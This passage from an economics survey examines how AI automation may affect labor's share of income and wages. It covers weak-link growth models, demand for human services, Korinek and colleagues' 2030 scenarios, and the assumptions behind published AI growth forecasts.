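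Jones and Tonetti treat estimates of the elasticity between capital and labor as an upper limit on the elasticity between tasks. When wages rise, customers buy relatively less of the work people do and more of the work machines do, and firms move some tasks from people to machines. The elasticity between capital and labor includes both responses, while the elasticity between tasks includes only the first. So if the elasticity between capital and labor is 0.5, the elasticity between tasks must be below 0.5.

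This supports the assumption that tasks are complements, as long as the estimates that put the elasticity between capital and labor below one are right. If Karabarbounis is correct that the long-run elasticity is above one, the upper limit is too high to show whether tasks are complements.

### Whether people will remain the weak links

Even a correct estimate of the elasticity does not show which tasks machines will learn to do, because the data come from decades when machines could do only some of the work. In Restrepo's model, AI eventually takes over every bottleneck, and capital and labor then become perfect substitutes, no matter how low the elasticity between tasks is.

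In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) argues that the parameters of Jones and Tonetti's model may change. AI could make research more productive, for example by helping scientists find and combine earlier work. In the model, new ideas improve machines across all tasks at once, whereas real companies have a strong incentive to work on the bottlenecks. Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model. Their numbers would grow through investment and could make up for the slow growth of human labor. He has not built such a model, and he acknowledges that proposing changes is much easier than working them out.

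Bayesian Investor expects robots to match people at general physical work around 2030 and the economy to grow at least 30 percent a year by 2040. On this view, the remaining weak links would mostly be things like energy. People might still care for dementia patients or play sports, but the economy could grow without more of that work.

Complementary tasks guarantee that income flows to something scarce, but not necessarily to workers. If 100 units of energy replaced the 100 workers in this section's first table, output and prices would stay the same, but the owners of energy would collect the share of income that went to labor, first 91 percent and then 99 percent. Conversable Economist makes a related point about land and natural resources, which AI cannot create.

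Jones and Tonetti's model allows for this outcome, since full automation is one of their three futures. They disagree with the critics largely about timing, and history partly supports them. Companies have always had reason to automate their most expensive bottlenecks, so the measured rate of 1.7 percent a year already reflects that incentive. Electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet transformed production, yet US income per person has kept growing at about 2 percent a year for 150 years. Driverless cars completed a desert race organized by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in 2005, and they are still spreading two decades later.

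Jones also gives the example of radiologists. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that medical schools should stop training them, but there are now more radiologists, and they earn more. Reading scans is only part of their job, and automating that part can make the rest more valuable. Jones expects the opposite for Uber drivers, because AI can take over their whole job. *To Thrive Alongside AI, Find the Bottlenecks*, KQED's interview with Ben Jones, a coauthor of the paper with Aghion, presents a stronger version of the argument, that automation always creates new bottlenecks that only people can resolve.

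The historical record is good evidence that new technology spreads slowly, but weaker evidence that some work will always need people, because no earlier machine could learn to do most kinds of work. The estimates of past automation can't resolve this question either. All three of Jones and Tonetti's scenarios fit the same data from 1950 to 2023, and the fraction of tasks that people keep is an illustrative assumption rather than an estimate.

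## The case that demand for human work holds labor's share up

People may keep doing some work that machines can do equally well, because customers want a person to do it. A robot could play a concert without mistakes, but many people buy tickets to hear a human musician. Philip Trammell, Korinek's coauthor on the growth survey, calls such products human-intrinsic goods in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), published by the research group Forethought. If people want enough of these goods, labor could remain a weak link even after AI has overcome every technical limit. Restrepo's model excludes this possibility by assuming that enough compute can replace the human touch.

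### The relational sector

The economist Alex Imas predicts in his April 2026 essay *What will be scarce?* that AI will make standard products cheap and that people will then spend more in what he calls the relational sector, where a person's involvement is part of what the customer buys. He includes nursing, teaching, therapy, childcare and hospitality as well as the arts.

Imas points to farming as a precedent. It employed about 40 percent of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2 percent today. Research he cites attributes over three-quarters of such shifts to rising incomes, which change what people want to buy, and the rest to the price changes behind Baumol's cost disease. He therefore expects spending to move toward human services even if automation advances equally fast in every industry.

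Imas also reports an experiment in which people bid for art prints. Bidders valued a human-made print 44 percent more when it was the only copy, and an AI-made print 21 percent more. He concludes that people see AI's products as inherently easy to copy. A premium for unique art is weak evidence about nursing, because patients don't pay for exclusivity.

Adam Ozimek makes a similar case in *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*, published in February 2026 by the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank. The player piano dates from 1895, and recorded music now costs almost nothing, yet more than 200,000 Americans work as musicians or composers, the most since at least 1850. Chili's restaurants introduced tablets for ordering and paying in 2013, but the United States still has 1.9 million waiters.

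These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. A reader of Ozimek's essay pointed out that the US population is about four and a half times as large as it was in 1900, while the number of musicians is only two and a half times as large, so there are far fewer musicians per person. Waiters also do work that a tablet can't, such as carrying food.

The same problem affects Imas's estimate that relational industries employ nearly 50 million Americans. Many of those people have jobs because no machine can yet do the work. Imas expects AI to take over the routine parts and leave the human contact to people. A doctor might stop filling in insurance forms but still deliver the diagnosis and comfort the patient. In a June 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Imas said that economists lack data on how much extra customers would pay to keep a person in such jobs.

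Chess is a clearer case, because computers have outplayed the best humans for decades and the human game is still very popular. Daniel Susskind, in *What will remain for people to do?*, uses it to show that people can value how someone does a task as well as the result. He doubts this will protect doctors who make diagnoses, since patients care mostly about the right answer. He sees better prospects for work in which people want someone to feel what they are going through, such as comforting the dying.

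Imas argues that labor will remain a substantial part of the economy, though he does not predict that it will keep its present share of income.

### Trammell's example

Trammell shows that even a weak taste for human services could give labor nearly all income. He describes people's preferences with a utility function, a formula for the satisfaction they get from what they consume:

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

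K is the quantity of machine-made goods per person, and L is the quantity of human services. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human services at most 1, so people could live well without human services.

Prices depend on how much satisfaction one more unit adds, which is 10e^(−K) for machine goods and e^(−L) for human services. If prices were not in this proportion, people could gain by buying less of one and more of the other. Multiplying quantities by prices gives

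labor share = L·e^(−L) ÷ (L·e^(−L) + 10K·e^(−K)).

The number of people limits the supply of human services, so L can stay at 1 while K grows.

| Machine goods per person | Price of machine goods relative to human services | Labor share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9% |
| 2 | 3.7 | 12% |
| 5 | 0.18 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.0012 | 99% |

Between the last two rows, the quantity of machine goods doubles and their relative price falls by a factor of about 150, so their owners earn much less. Total satisfaction rises by less than 1 percent. Labor's share goes up because people already have almost all the machine goods they could want. Any formula that caps the satisfaction from machine goods would eventually have the same effect.

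### Why growth models leave this out

Most growth models have a single product, output, which people can consume or turn into new machines at a fixed rate. In such a model, labor's share stays high only if producing everything, including machines, requires people. But concertgoers who want a human pianist probably don't care whether people built the piano factory's robots. If robot factories did need people, the shortage of workers would slow the growth of the machine stock and delay the abundance that raises labor's share in Trammell's example.

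Trammell therefore gives machines and consumption separate equations. Machines build more machines without human labor, while consumers' satisfaction depends on both machine goods and human services. The machine stock can then grow very fast while human services stay scarce. Trammell and Korinek set aside a similar economy in their survey because labor's share was stable only if the elasticity of substitution between the two was exactly one. In the new example, the elasticity falls below one as machine goods become plentiful.

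Growth models also tend to assume homothetic preferences, meaning that rich and poor households divide their budgets the same way. This rules out luxuries, so growth can't shift spending toward human services simply by making people richer.

Ray and Mookherjee (2021), in *Growth, automation, and the long-run share of labor*, show how much labor's share depends on this assumption. In one version of their model, machines can build themselves and take over most industries, but some, such as live music, always need people. If the share of spending on each industry stabilizes as incomes grow, labor's long-run share of income can't exceed the share of spending that goes to the industries that need people. That share of spending falls to zero if customers buy much less as human services become more expensive. Trammell's example has the opposite result because its customers are willing to pay the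 higher prices.

Ray and Mookherjee also describe how labor could keep its share without any protected industries. Suppose people divide their spending equally among n goods, with n rising as they get richer, and machines have taken over only the first √n. Goods that still employ people then receive 90 percent of spending when there are 100 goods and 99 percent when there are 10,000. Labor keeps its share because demand moves to new goods faster than automation does, but Ray and Mookherjee stress that this requires a strong and lasting shift in demand toward human work.

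### Why Trammell still expects a low share

Trammell thinks demand for human services will probably slow the fall in labor's share without stopping it. One reason is that people keep inventing new things to buy, such as cars and smartphones. Singers still receive a negligible share of spending, although an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend nearly everything on singers.

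To include inventions in the example, Trammell changes the machine-goods term to N(1 − e^(−K/N)), where N rises as people or AI invent new products. If N always equals K and L is still 1, the labor share becomes 1 ÷ (1 + K). Labor's share is then 9 percent at ten units of machine goods per person, compared with 99 percent in the earlier table, and 1 percent at 100 units.

US history gives this argument some support. In *The Race Between Preferences and Technology*, Hubmer (2023) found that richer households spend a larger part of their budgets on labor-intensive products, so growth alone should raise labor's share. But the share fell, because technology made production more capital-intensive. Trammell suspects that new products explain much of this, although Hubmer's model has a fixed list of 362 goods. Hubmer's measure of labor intensity also counts factory and warehouse work along the supply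 chain, so the finding is not direct evidence of a taste for human contact.

Below his essay, Imas replied to Trammell that new products will include new human services, and that singers are too narrow a category. Trammell agreed that if medicine and coffee shops count as partly relational, the relational share may have risen a lot. This weakens the Mongolian example. But medicine and teaching grew while only people could do them, so their growth can't show whether customers will still choose people when machines do the work equally well.

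Trammell also argues that labor won't be the only thing in short supply. Natural beaches, historical artifacts and patented products will stay scarce too. Other goods, such as weapons, lawyers and advertising, are valuable because they help people beat their rivals. If everyone has twice as much advertising, each ad may be worth half as much, so total spending on ads stays the same.

This is a good reason to expect a share well below 99 percent, but a weaker reason to expect one near zero. If people in the example spent as much on advertising as on human services, labor's share would approach 50 percent. It would go to zero only if spending on some other good kept growing relative to spending on human services. Trammell suggests this could happen with military equipment if the side with the most always won.

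Time is another constraint, since a concert costs an evening as well as the price of a ticket. Trammell illustrates this with the formula

u = (1 − L) × N(1 − e^(−K)) + L,

where L is now the fraction of a person's time that goes to human services and N is the quality of machine-made experiences. Once N(1 − e^(−K)) is greater than 1, time with machines is always better, and people would turn down human services even if they were free. Trammell expects this of riders who prefer Waymo's driverless taxis to Uber.

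The result is all-or-nothing because the formula gives every hour with people the same value. If the first hour each week were worth more than the tenth, people would still pay for some hours. The argument also applies better to entertainment than to care, because a human nurse doesn't have to take up more of a patient's time than a robot would.

### What the richest owners buy

In Trammell's example, human services are a luxury. Suppose there are five units of machine goods and one unit of human services per person, and the average budget is $100. A unit of machine goods then costs about $10 and a unit of human services about $52. At these prices, people with different budgets would spend as follows.

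| Budget | Spending on human services | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|
| $38 or less | $0 | 0% |
| $50 | $10 | 20% |
| $100 | $52 | 52% |
| $1,000 | $813 | 81% |

Above $38, people spend about 85 cents of each extra dollar on human services. Moving $5 from someone with $30 to someone with $1,000 therefore adds about $4 to the demand for human services. Taking the $5 from someone with $100 instead would leave demand unchanged. In this example, concentrating wealth raises demand only when the money comes from people who are too poor to buy human services. A forecast of labor's share therefore depends on how consumption is distributed as well as on its total.

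In the United States in 2022, the richest fifth of households spent about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth, and Imas reports that the gap was much larger for in-person dining, entertainment and education. Ozimek, however, expects redistribution to increase demand for human services, because more people could afford restaurant meals and personal trainers.

If ownership becomes very concentrated, the limited time owners have to use human services favors Ozimek's view. Suppose only the richest 1 percent of adults buy these services, and each has one attendant for all 16 waking hours. That takes 112 hours of work a week, or about three full-time jobs per owner, enough to employ only 3 percent of adults. Having ten attendants at a time would employ 28 percent. Handmade goods could employ more people because they take up less of the buyer's time.

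Owners may also choose not to consume. Patel notes that Mark Zuckerberg could take more of his wealth out of Meta and spend it, but lets the company build data centers instead. Such investment still creates work today, but will stop doing so once machines can build data centers and everything that goes into them.

Trammell adds that people who never feel they have enough capital will save the most and end up with most of the wealth. Labor's share of income will then depend on what they buy, which may be almost entirely machines. They might want to explore space, live much longer or be richer than their rivals. Imas replies that the return on capital will fall as machines become plentiful, so the rich will have less reason to save and will consume more. He concedes that this doesn't apply to people who want wealth for its own sake. In the past, such people died and their heirs or foundations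 spent the money, but Trammell thinks much longer lives could change that.

Concentrated ownership supports demand for human work if the owners spend heavily on services and handmade goods, but weakens it if they keep reinvesting in an automated economy.

### A few stars or many workers

Some income will probably always go to people. Benzell and Fradkin discuss the pidyon haben, a Jewish ceremony in which parents of a firstborn son pay five silver coins to a member of the priestly family. Such payments could keep labor's share above zero without supporting many workers.

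Even if labor's share stays high, most of it might go to a few workers. Millions of people can watch the same football match, so a few players could earn a large part of all labor income. Trammell notes that if a few top entertainers kept labor's share up, everyone else's wages could still shrink toward zero as a fraction of GDP. Demand for care and teaching spreads income more widely, because a nurse or teacher can look after only a limited number of people.

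Suppose labor's share falls from 60 to 30 percent, and a few stars receive 25 of the remaining 30 points. Everyone else's wages then add up to 5 percent of income, and output per worker would have to grow twelvefold to keep their average wage where it is today. If ordinary workers received the full 30 percent, output per worker would only have to double.

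## How fast capital can grow decides who gains by 2030

The arguments about robots, weak links and human services are mostly about an economy with abundant machines. Over the next few years, companies will still be building data centers and competing for chips. How AI's gains are divided between workers and owners by 2030 may therefore depend more on how quickly the economy can add capital than on what it looks like in the long run.

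### When the price of capital stays fixed

In *Robot Arithmetic*, Caselli and Manning (2017) show that under certain conditions new technology must raise the average wage, even if it replaces workers. Suppose an economy uses $350 of capital to produce $100 a year. Owners rent out the capital for 11.5 percent of its value, or about $40, and workers receive the other $60. A new technology then lets the same workers and capital produce $103. If the rental price stays the same, owners still receive $40 and workers receive $63, a 5 percent raise.

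The technology may also make it profitable to install more machines. In a competitive market, a new machine earns only what it adds to output, so its income doesn't come out of wages. Labor's share can still fall, because the new machines' income adds to total income.

The proof requires competitive markets, constant returns to scale and a fixed interest rate. If there are many kinds of goods and workers, it also requires that machines and other investment goods not become more expensive relative to consumer goods. Workers can still lose in some occupations, but not in all of them.

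The assumption of a fixed interest rate matters most for the next few years. If the rental price rises by 5 percent, owners collect $42 of the $103, and the workers' gain shrinks from $3 to $1. Caselli and Manning treat this increase as hypothetical. They compare economies that have finished adjusting to a technology, without modeling the adjustment itself, and see no clear reason for the technology to raise interest rates permanently.

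### The inputs to the 2030 scenarios

Korinek and colleagues model the adjustment in the United States. In their model, AI affects only cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ 62 percent of workers. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, so tasks are gross complements.

All three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026. AI could then affect about 14 percent of human tasks, and people or firms used it about a tenth of the time they did those tasks. The first estimate comes from records of how people use Anthropic's assistant Claude at work, and the second draws on a Census Bureau survey of companies. The 2030 values are assumptions, and Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to them.

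| Assumption for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people or firms use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain when they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Part of AI use that is automation | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026 about what AI will be able to do and how much people will use it. When they ran the answers through the model, the median result was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6 percent higher in 2030 than without AI.

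### Dividing the productivity gain

In the substantial scenario, people or firms use AI for 0.30 × 0.40, or 12 percent, of human tasks. The model measures productivity gains in logarithms, in which a 57 percent gain is 0.45. Because human work starts with 60 percent of income, productivity in the whole economy rises by

0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032,

or about 3 percent. Under competition, the gain has to reach either workers, as higher wages, or owners, as a higher rental price for capital. To a first approximation,

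0.6 × wage increase + 0.4 × rental price increase = 0.032.

If the rental price doesn't change, the wage rises by 0.032 ÷ 0.6, or about 5.5 percent, as Caselli and Manning's result implies. But automation increases the demand for capital, and Korinek and colleagues assume that the economy supplies more of it only at a higher price:

percentage increase in capital = 3 × percentage increase in rental price.

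The number 3 is the elasticity of capital supply. The supply schedule is adapted from *Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2022), in which households hold more wealth when it earns a higher return.

With an elasticity of 3, the rental price rises 4.6 percent. That takes 0.4 × 0.045 = 0.018 of the gain and leaves 0.014 for workers, which raises the wage by about 2.4 percent. The exact solution gives a wage gain of 1.9 percent, roughly a third of what workers would gain if capital were unlimited.

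The same reasoning gives a wage equation for any scenario:

wage increase ≈ (tasks affected × how often AI is used × productivity gain) − ⅔ × rental price increase.

The amount of automation does not appear in this equation. It affects the average wage only by increasing demand for capital, which raises its rental price. Korinek and colleagues added a rising return to capital after outside economists commented on an early draft, according to *What will our economic future look like?*, Anthropic's interactive guide to the scenarios.

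### Why labor's share falls

Automation reduces labor's share directly, because the entire payment for an automated task moves to capital. In the substantial scenario, firms automate three-quarters of the tasks they use AI for, and new tasks replace a quarter of those. Labor's share therefore falls by 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.12, or almost 7 percent of its starting value.

The weak-link effect offsets part of the loss. As automated work becomes cheaper, customers spend more of their budgets on work that people still do, which adds about 2 percent to labor's share.

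Complementarity lowers labor's share by another 1.5 percent when capital is scarce. The higher rental price of capital makes machine work more expensive, and customers don't cut back on it in proportion.

Together, these effects lower labor's share by about 6 percent, from 60 percent of income to just over 56 percent. The wage equals labor's share times output per worker, so if the wage is 2 percent higher and the share is 6 percent lower, output per worker must be about 8 percent higher. Productivity accounts for about 3 of those 8 points. The other 5 come from extra capital that somebody has to finance, which makes the capital stock 13.8 percent larger than it would be without AI.

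### Results for the three scenarios

The figures in this table are percentage differences from the no-AI path at the start of 2030, except those for labor's share, growth, the return to capital and unemployment.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | +1.6 | +8.3 | +32.4 |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labor share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
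| Total labor income | +0.6 | +1.4 | +0.5 |
| Total capital income | +3.1 | +18.9 | +81.4 |
| Capital stock | +2.3 | +13.8 | +56.3 |
| Net return to capital (6.5% without AI) | 6.6% | 7.0% | 8.3% |
| Average wage | +0.7 | +2.1 | +9.7 |
| Cognitive wages | +0.4 | −0.3 | −11.5 |
| Other wages | +1.1 | +5.9 | +33.6 |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, labor's share of income falls by about a quarter while GDP rises by about a third, so workers as a group gain almost nothing. The average wage rises, but only enough to offset the roughly 8 percent drop in employment.

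Nearly all of the extra output goes to owners of capital. Capital income is 81 percent higher because there is 56 percent more capital and each unit earns 16 percent more before depreciation (1.56 × 1.16 = 1.81).

Someone who owned the same amount of capital with and without AI would gain much less than 81 percent. After depreciation, that person's income would be about 28 percent higher, because the net return rises from 6.5 to 8.3 percent. The rest of the increase goes to whoever finances the additional capital.

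The effects on workers also differ by occupation. Electricians and builders gain because AI doesn't do their work and a larger economy needs more of it. Cognitive workers could also gain by moving into such jobs, but switching is slow, so many end up unemployed or with lower pay. How many lose their jobs and how far pay falls depend on how quickly wages adjust. If cognitive wages fell immediately to the level at which everyone could find work, they would be 42 percent below the no-AI path, and overall unemployment would be 3.1 percent. If wages adjusted very slowly, cognitive pay would be 2.8 percent above that path, but unemployment would reach 15.2 percent.

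Korinek and colleagues calculate that restoring the income lost in cognitive occupations would take about 9 percent of GDP, roughly the cost of Social Security and Medicare combined. The rest of the economy would still be more than 20 percent better off, but the researchers know of no precedent for transfers on this scale in response to technological change.

The economist Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, finds this too pessimistic. Over ten years, much of the adjustment could happen as accountants retire and young people train as nurses instead, though Tabarrok concedes that this would not help much by 2030. Governments could also help workers by taxing consumption instead of wages. US unemployment benefits grew quickly in 2020, to about 2.5 percent of GDP, but that is still far short of 9 percent.

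### What happens if capital grows more slowly

Nobody has measured the elasticity of capital supply for an AI boom, so Korinek and colleagues reran two of the scenarios with other values for it and changed nothing else.

| Elasticity of capital supply | 1 | 3 | 6 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Substantial scenario** | | | | |
| GDP | +6.4 | +8.3 | +9.1 | +10.0 |
| Average wage | −1.6 | +2.1 | +3.7 | +5.6 |
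| Labor share | 55.1% | 56.1% | 56.5% | 57.0% |
| **Extreme scenario** | | | | |
| GDP | +21.3 | +32.4 | +37.2 | +43.3 |
| Average wage | −9.2 | +9.7 | +18.3 | +30.1 |
| Labor share | 41.2% | 45.2% | 46.9% | 49.1% |
| Net return to capital | 10.3% | 8.3% | 7.5% | 6.5% |
| Capital stock | +33.5 | +56.3 | +67.1 | +82.2 |

In the extreme scenario, the same AI technology either lowers the average wage by 9 percent or raises it by 30 percent, depending on how easily the economy can add capital. In the lowest case, workers earn less than they do today. Labor's share falls sharply in every case, even where wages rise most, so the share alone is a poor measure of how workers are doing.

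In the extreme scenario, total labor income (GDP times labor's share) ranges from about 17 percent below the no-AI path to about 17 percent above it, depending on how responsive capital is. The scenario shows flat labor income only because it assumes an elasticity of 3. Tabarrok cites it as evidence that labor's share can fall dramatically without reducing total labor income. This can happen, but if capital is less responsive, labor income falls too.

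A value of 3 may be too high for such a short period. Moll and colleagues' work implies a long-run value of about 6, but the economy in their model takes decades to adjust, and they note that much of the evidence points to a less responsive supply of capital. Korinek and colleagues halved that figure to 3. They acknowledge that this is higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply, but they chose it because investors around the world can finance data centers, and companies can build them in a year or two.

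The amount of investment in the extreme scenario is also hard to believe. In the model, the capital stock without AI is worth about three and a half years of GDP, so making it 56 percent larger would cost nearly two years of GDP, or about $65 trillion. Almost all of that investment would have to happen between mid-2026 and the start of 2030, on top of normal investment, and it would equal about half of US output over that period. In the substantial scenario, the extra capital would cost about $16 trillion, or 14 percent of output over the period.

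Foreign investors could pay for some of this. The model also assumes that all capital loses 5 percent of its value a year. Computers lose value much faster, so the same yearly rental payment implies a smaller stock of them, and the true cost could be well below $65 trillion. Even so, the extreme scenario probably requires either a slower expansion of AI or a higher return to capital than its baseline assumes, and a higher return would mean lower wages.

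*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) reaches a similar result with a different model. If firms can rent unlimited capital at a fixed world price, automation raises the wage by 2.8 percent. If the capital stock can't grow, displaced workers compete for the remaining jobs while capital becomes more expensive, and the wage falls by 9 to 10 percent.

In that model, scarce capital also makes automation less attractive. Capital's rental price rises from 15.8 percent to about 17 percent, and the saving from automating a task shrinks from 20 percent to 3 or 4 percent. In the three scenarios with the most automation, the model has no solution in which machines remain cheaper than people. Firms would presumably automate less then, which limits how far wages can fall.

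### Automation that saves little

Workers do worst when AI takes over many tasks but does them only slightly more cheaply. If AI does a $100 contract review for $95, the economy saves $5, but labor loses $100. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call this "so-so" automation. If capital is plentiful, the displaced workers find other work with enough equipment to make them productive, and the average wage rises slightly. If capital is scarce, the new AI systems use capital that the rest of the economy needs, and its rental price can easily rise by more than the $5 saving.

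Korinek and colleagues give an approximate formula for the elasticity of capital supply above which the average wage rises. Using their values for the labor share and the elasticity between tasks, it becomes

minimum elasticity ≈ [automation share × ((1 − new tasks per automated task) ÷ gain − 0.5) − 0.1] ÷ 0.6.

In the substantial scenario, the elasticity of capital supply must be at least about 1.3 to keep the average wage from falling. If firms automated 90 percent of the tasks for which they used AI, created no new tasks and gained only about 10 percent per task, it would have to be about 14, more than four times the baseline.

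Workers can lose even when the savings from AI are large. In another run, Korinek and colleagues keep the substantial scenario's 57 percent productivity gain and its level of AI use, but take the automation share, the lack of new tasks and the slow re-employment from the extreme scenario. They also set the elasticity of capital supply to 1. GDP is then 7.2 percent higher than without AI, but total labor income falls by 4.3 percent of no-AI GDP, so capital income must rise by about 11.5 percent of no-AI GDP. Restoring the cognitive occupations' income would take 84 percent of the GDP gain, compared with a little over a third in the extreme scenario.

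### Can a lower labor share raise wages?

Autor and Kausik (2026) are more optimistic in *Resolving the automation paradox*. They argue that in all twelve industrialized countries they study, including the United States, labor's share is so high that automation would raise average wages by reducing it.

Their argument starts from the wage identity. A lower labor share reduces the wage directly, but if automation causes the decline, output per worker also rises. They prove that, in a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, the labor share that gives the highest wage depends only on the amount of capital per worker. When the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is one, their formula is

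wage = labor share × A × (capital per hour of work)^(1 − labor share),

where A is the overall level of productivity. For the United States, they estimate that a 1 percent fall in labor's share raises the average wage by 2.4 percent. They attribute about 16 percent of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling share.

For the wage to rise by 2.4 percent while labor's share falls by 1 percent, output per hour has to rise by about 3.4 percent. In Korinek and colleagues' substantial and extreme scenarios, GDP rises far less, by about 1 percent for each 1 percent fall in labor's share, or just under 2 percent if capital is unlimited.

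The estimates differ partly because Korinek and colleagues assume a cost saving for each automated task, while Autor and Kausik infer the benefit of automation from the amount of capital per hour. That inference depends on the units used for capital. With $250 of capital per hour and a labor share of 60 percent, their formula implies that a 1 percent fall in the share raises the wage by about 2.3 percent. If we count the same capital in thousands of dollars, the figure becomes 0.25 per hour, and the formula implies that the same fall in the share lowers the wage by about 1.8 percent.

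The contradiction arises because the formula keeps A fixed when labor's share changes, which can be correct for at most one choice of units. The estimates of 2.4 percent and 16 percent are therefore weak evidence about AI. Wages can still rise as labor's share falls, as they do in the last column of the extreme scenario. Autor and Kausik add that their argument doesn't apply if labor's share falls because companies gain market power.

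### What the 2030 model leaves out

Korinek and colleagues do not model people's saving decisions. People who expect to be much richer in a few years have less reason to save now, so a boom could make capital scarcer just as companies need more of it. Korinek and colleagues write that including this link between growth and the return to capital could raise the return substantially. Under their wage equation, a higher return would leave less for workers.

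The model also leaves out robots. The 34 percent wage gain outside cognitive work depends on AI not automating physical jobs, and the scenarios stop in 2030 largely because of that assumption. Tabarrok's ten-year extension therefore covers years in which leaving out robots could matter much more.

The model also omits further improvements in machines at tasks they already did before 2024, which makes the results look worse for labor. In Jones and Tonetti's account of the past seventy years, such improvements held down capital's share by making machine work cheaper.

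Some economists who read the draft thought the model underestimates how much AI could speed up research. In the extreme scenario, faster research adds only 0.6 percent to the stock of ideas by 2030. The model also omits the possibility that lost wages reduce consumer spending and lead to more job losses, as Fortune (2026) pointed out.

Finally, the model doesn't divide capital income among households. Its forecasts for GDP, wages and labor's share would be the same whether an 81 percent increase in that income reached millions of people through pension funds or went mostly to a few founders and foreign investors.

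## What published forecasts assume about owners and consumers

Most AI growth forecasts don't model how capital income is divided among households. Some economists forecast only productivity or GDP. Others also model consumption, but they assign all income to a single household that represents everyone.

### Forecasts of the total

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews several forecasts and reports its own survey of economists and AI experts. At the low end, Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to total factor productivity, or 0.7 percent over ten years. In his view, most tasks that AI can affect are either worth little or beyond what it can yet do reliably.

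Acemoglu multiplies the cost saving on each task by that task's share of spending and adds up the results. Ownership doesn't affect the total, so a $30 saving on a contract review counts the same whether it goes to clients, workers or shareholders. Acemoglu separately expects labor's share to fall.

The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimates that AI will raise productivity and GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035 and 3.7 percent by 2075. Korinek and colleagues list a Penn Wharton forecast among those comparable to their substantial scenario, in which GDP is 8.3 percent higher by 2030. Karger and colleagues report figures much closer to the modest scenario.

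The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget forecasts for the US Congress, projects the whole economy, not just AI's effect. In its 2026 outlook, total factor productivity grows by about 0.8 percent a year from 2025 to 2029 and by 1.1 percent in the late 2040s.

At the other extreme, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research in several sectors, where progress in one helps the others. In one simulation, AI takes over all software research, automation in other sectors reaches 5 percent, and growth accelerates without limit within six years. One of the two feedback loops behind this result is financial, because higher output pays for more research. That loop depends on the people who receive the extra output spending it on research rather than on something else.

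### One household that owns everything

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model a representative household that decides each year how much to consume and how much to invest. Labor starts with 66 percent of income. In two of their four scenarios, AI learns to do every task, after 20 years in one and 5 years in the other.

Once that happens, each unit of capital produces 0.5 units of output a year, and the household's consumption grows according to

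growth = (output per unit of capital − depreciation − impatience) ÷ η.

Impatience is the rate at which the household discounts the future, and η is how quickly extra consumption loses value as the household gets richer. With the values Korinek and Suh choose, growth is (0.50 − 0.10 − 0.04) ÷ 2, or 18 percent a year.

The forecast of 18 percent growth depends partly on how much the household saves. For the economy to grow that fast, the household has to invest 56 percent of output. At the start of the simulation, investing about a quarter of output would be enough for 2 percent growth. If the household invested only 30 percent after full automation, growth would be 0.30 × 0.5 − 0.10, or 5 percent.

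In Korinek and Suh's model, wages collapse no matter how much the household saves. The starting values imply a wage of about 1.40, which falls to 0.50 under full automation. In the five-year scenario, the collapse begins in year 3, according to *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), in which Korinek summarizes the model. The household still keeps getting richer because it also owns the machines.

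Epoch AI makes a similar assumption in *GATE* (2025), a simulation that lets users set the parameters for AI progress and the economy. An imaginary planner maximizes the lifetime satisfaction of a representative household by dividing output among consumption, computing hardware, other equipment, and research on hardware and software.

Users of the model can choose whether workers whose tasks AI takes over move to other tasks or never work again. Those who never work again still consume as much as everyone else, because the model has only one level of consumption per person.

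Epoch AI chose a planner to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how AI markets will work, and it suggests that the results may be reasonable forecasts if those markets are competitive. Competition might produce the planner's level of output, but it would not give an unemployed worker the same consumption as a data center owner.

The table compares these forecasts with models from earlier sections. Dashes mark results that the forecasters state only for the economy as a whole.

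| Forecast | Horizon | Output | Labor share | Who owns capital | How consumption is set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Ten years | Productivity +0.07 points a year | Falls | — | — |
| Penn Wharton | 2035; 2075 | GDP +1.5%; +3.7% | — | — | — |
| CBO | Late 2040s | Productivity growth of 1.1% a year, with all causes included | — | — | — |
| Korinek and colleagues | 2030 | GDP +1.6% to +32.4% | 59.4% to 45.2% | Unspecified, may include foreigners | Unspecified |
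| Korinek and Suh, full automation | 5 or 20 years, then long run | Growth reaches 18% a year | From 66% toward 0% | One household | The household weighs present against future |
| *GATE* | Chosen by user | Depends on settings | Toward 0% once AI does every task | One household | A planner decides, with equal amounts per person |
| Davidson and colleagues | Six years | Growth without limit | — | — | — |
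| Trammell and Korinek, full automation | Long run | Growth accelerates | Toward 0% | — | People weigh present against future |
| Jones and Tonetti | Beyond 2100 | From slower growth to explosive growth | 0%, 63% or 100% | — | — |
| Karger and colleagues, economists' rapid scenario | 2050 | Growth of 3.5% a year | 45% | Richest tenth hold 80% of wealth | — |

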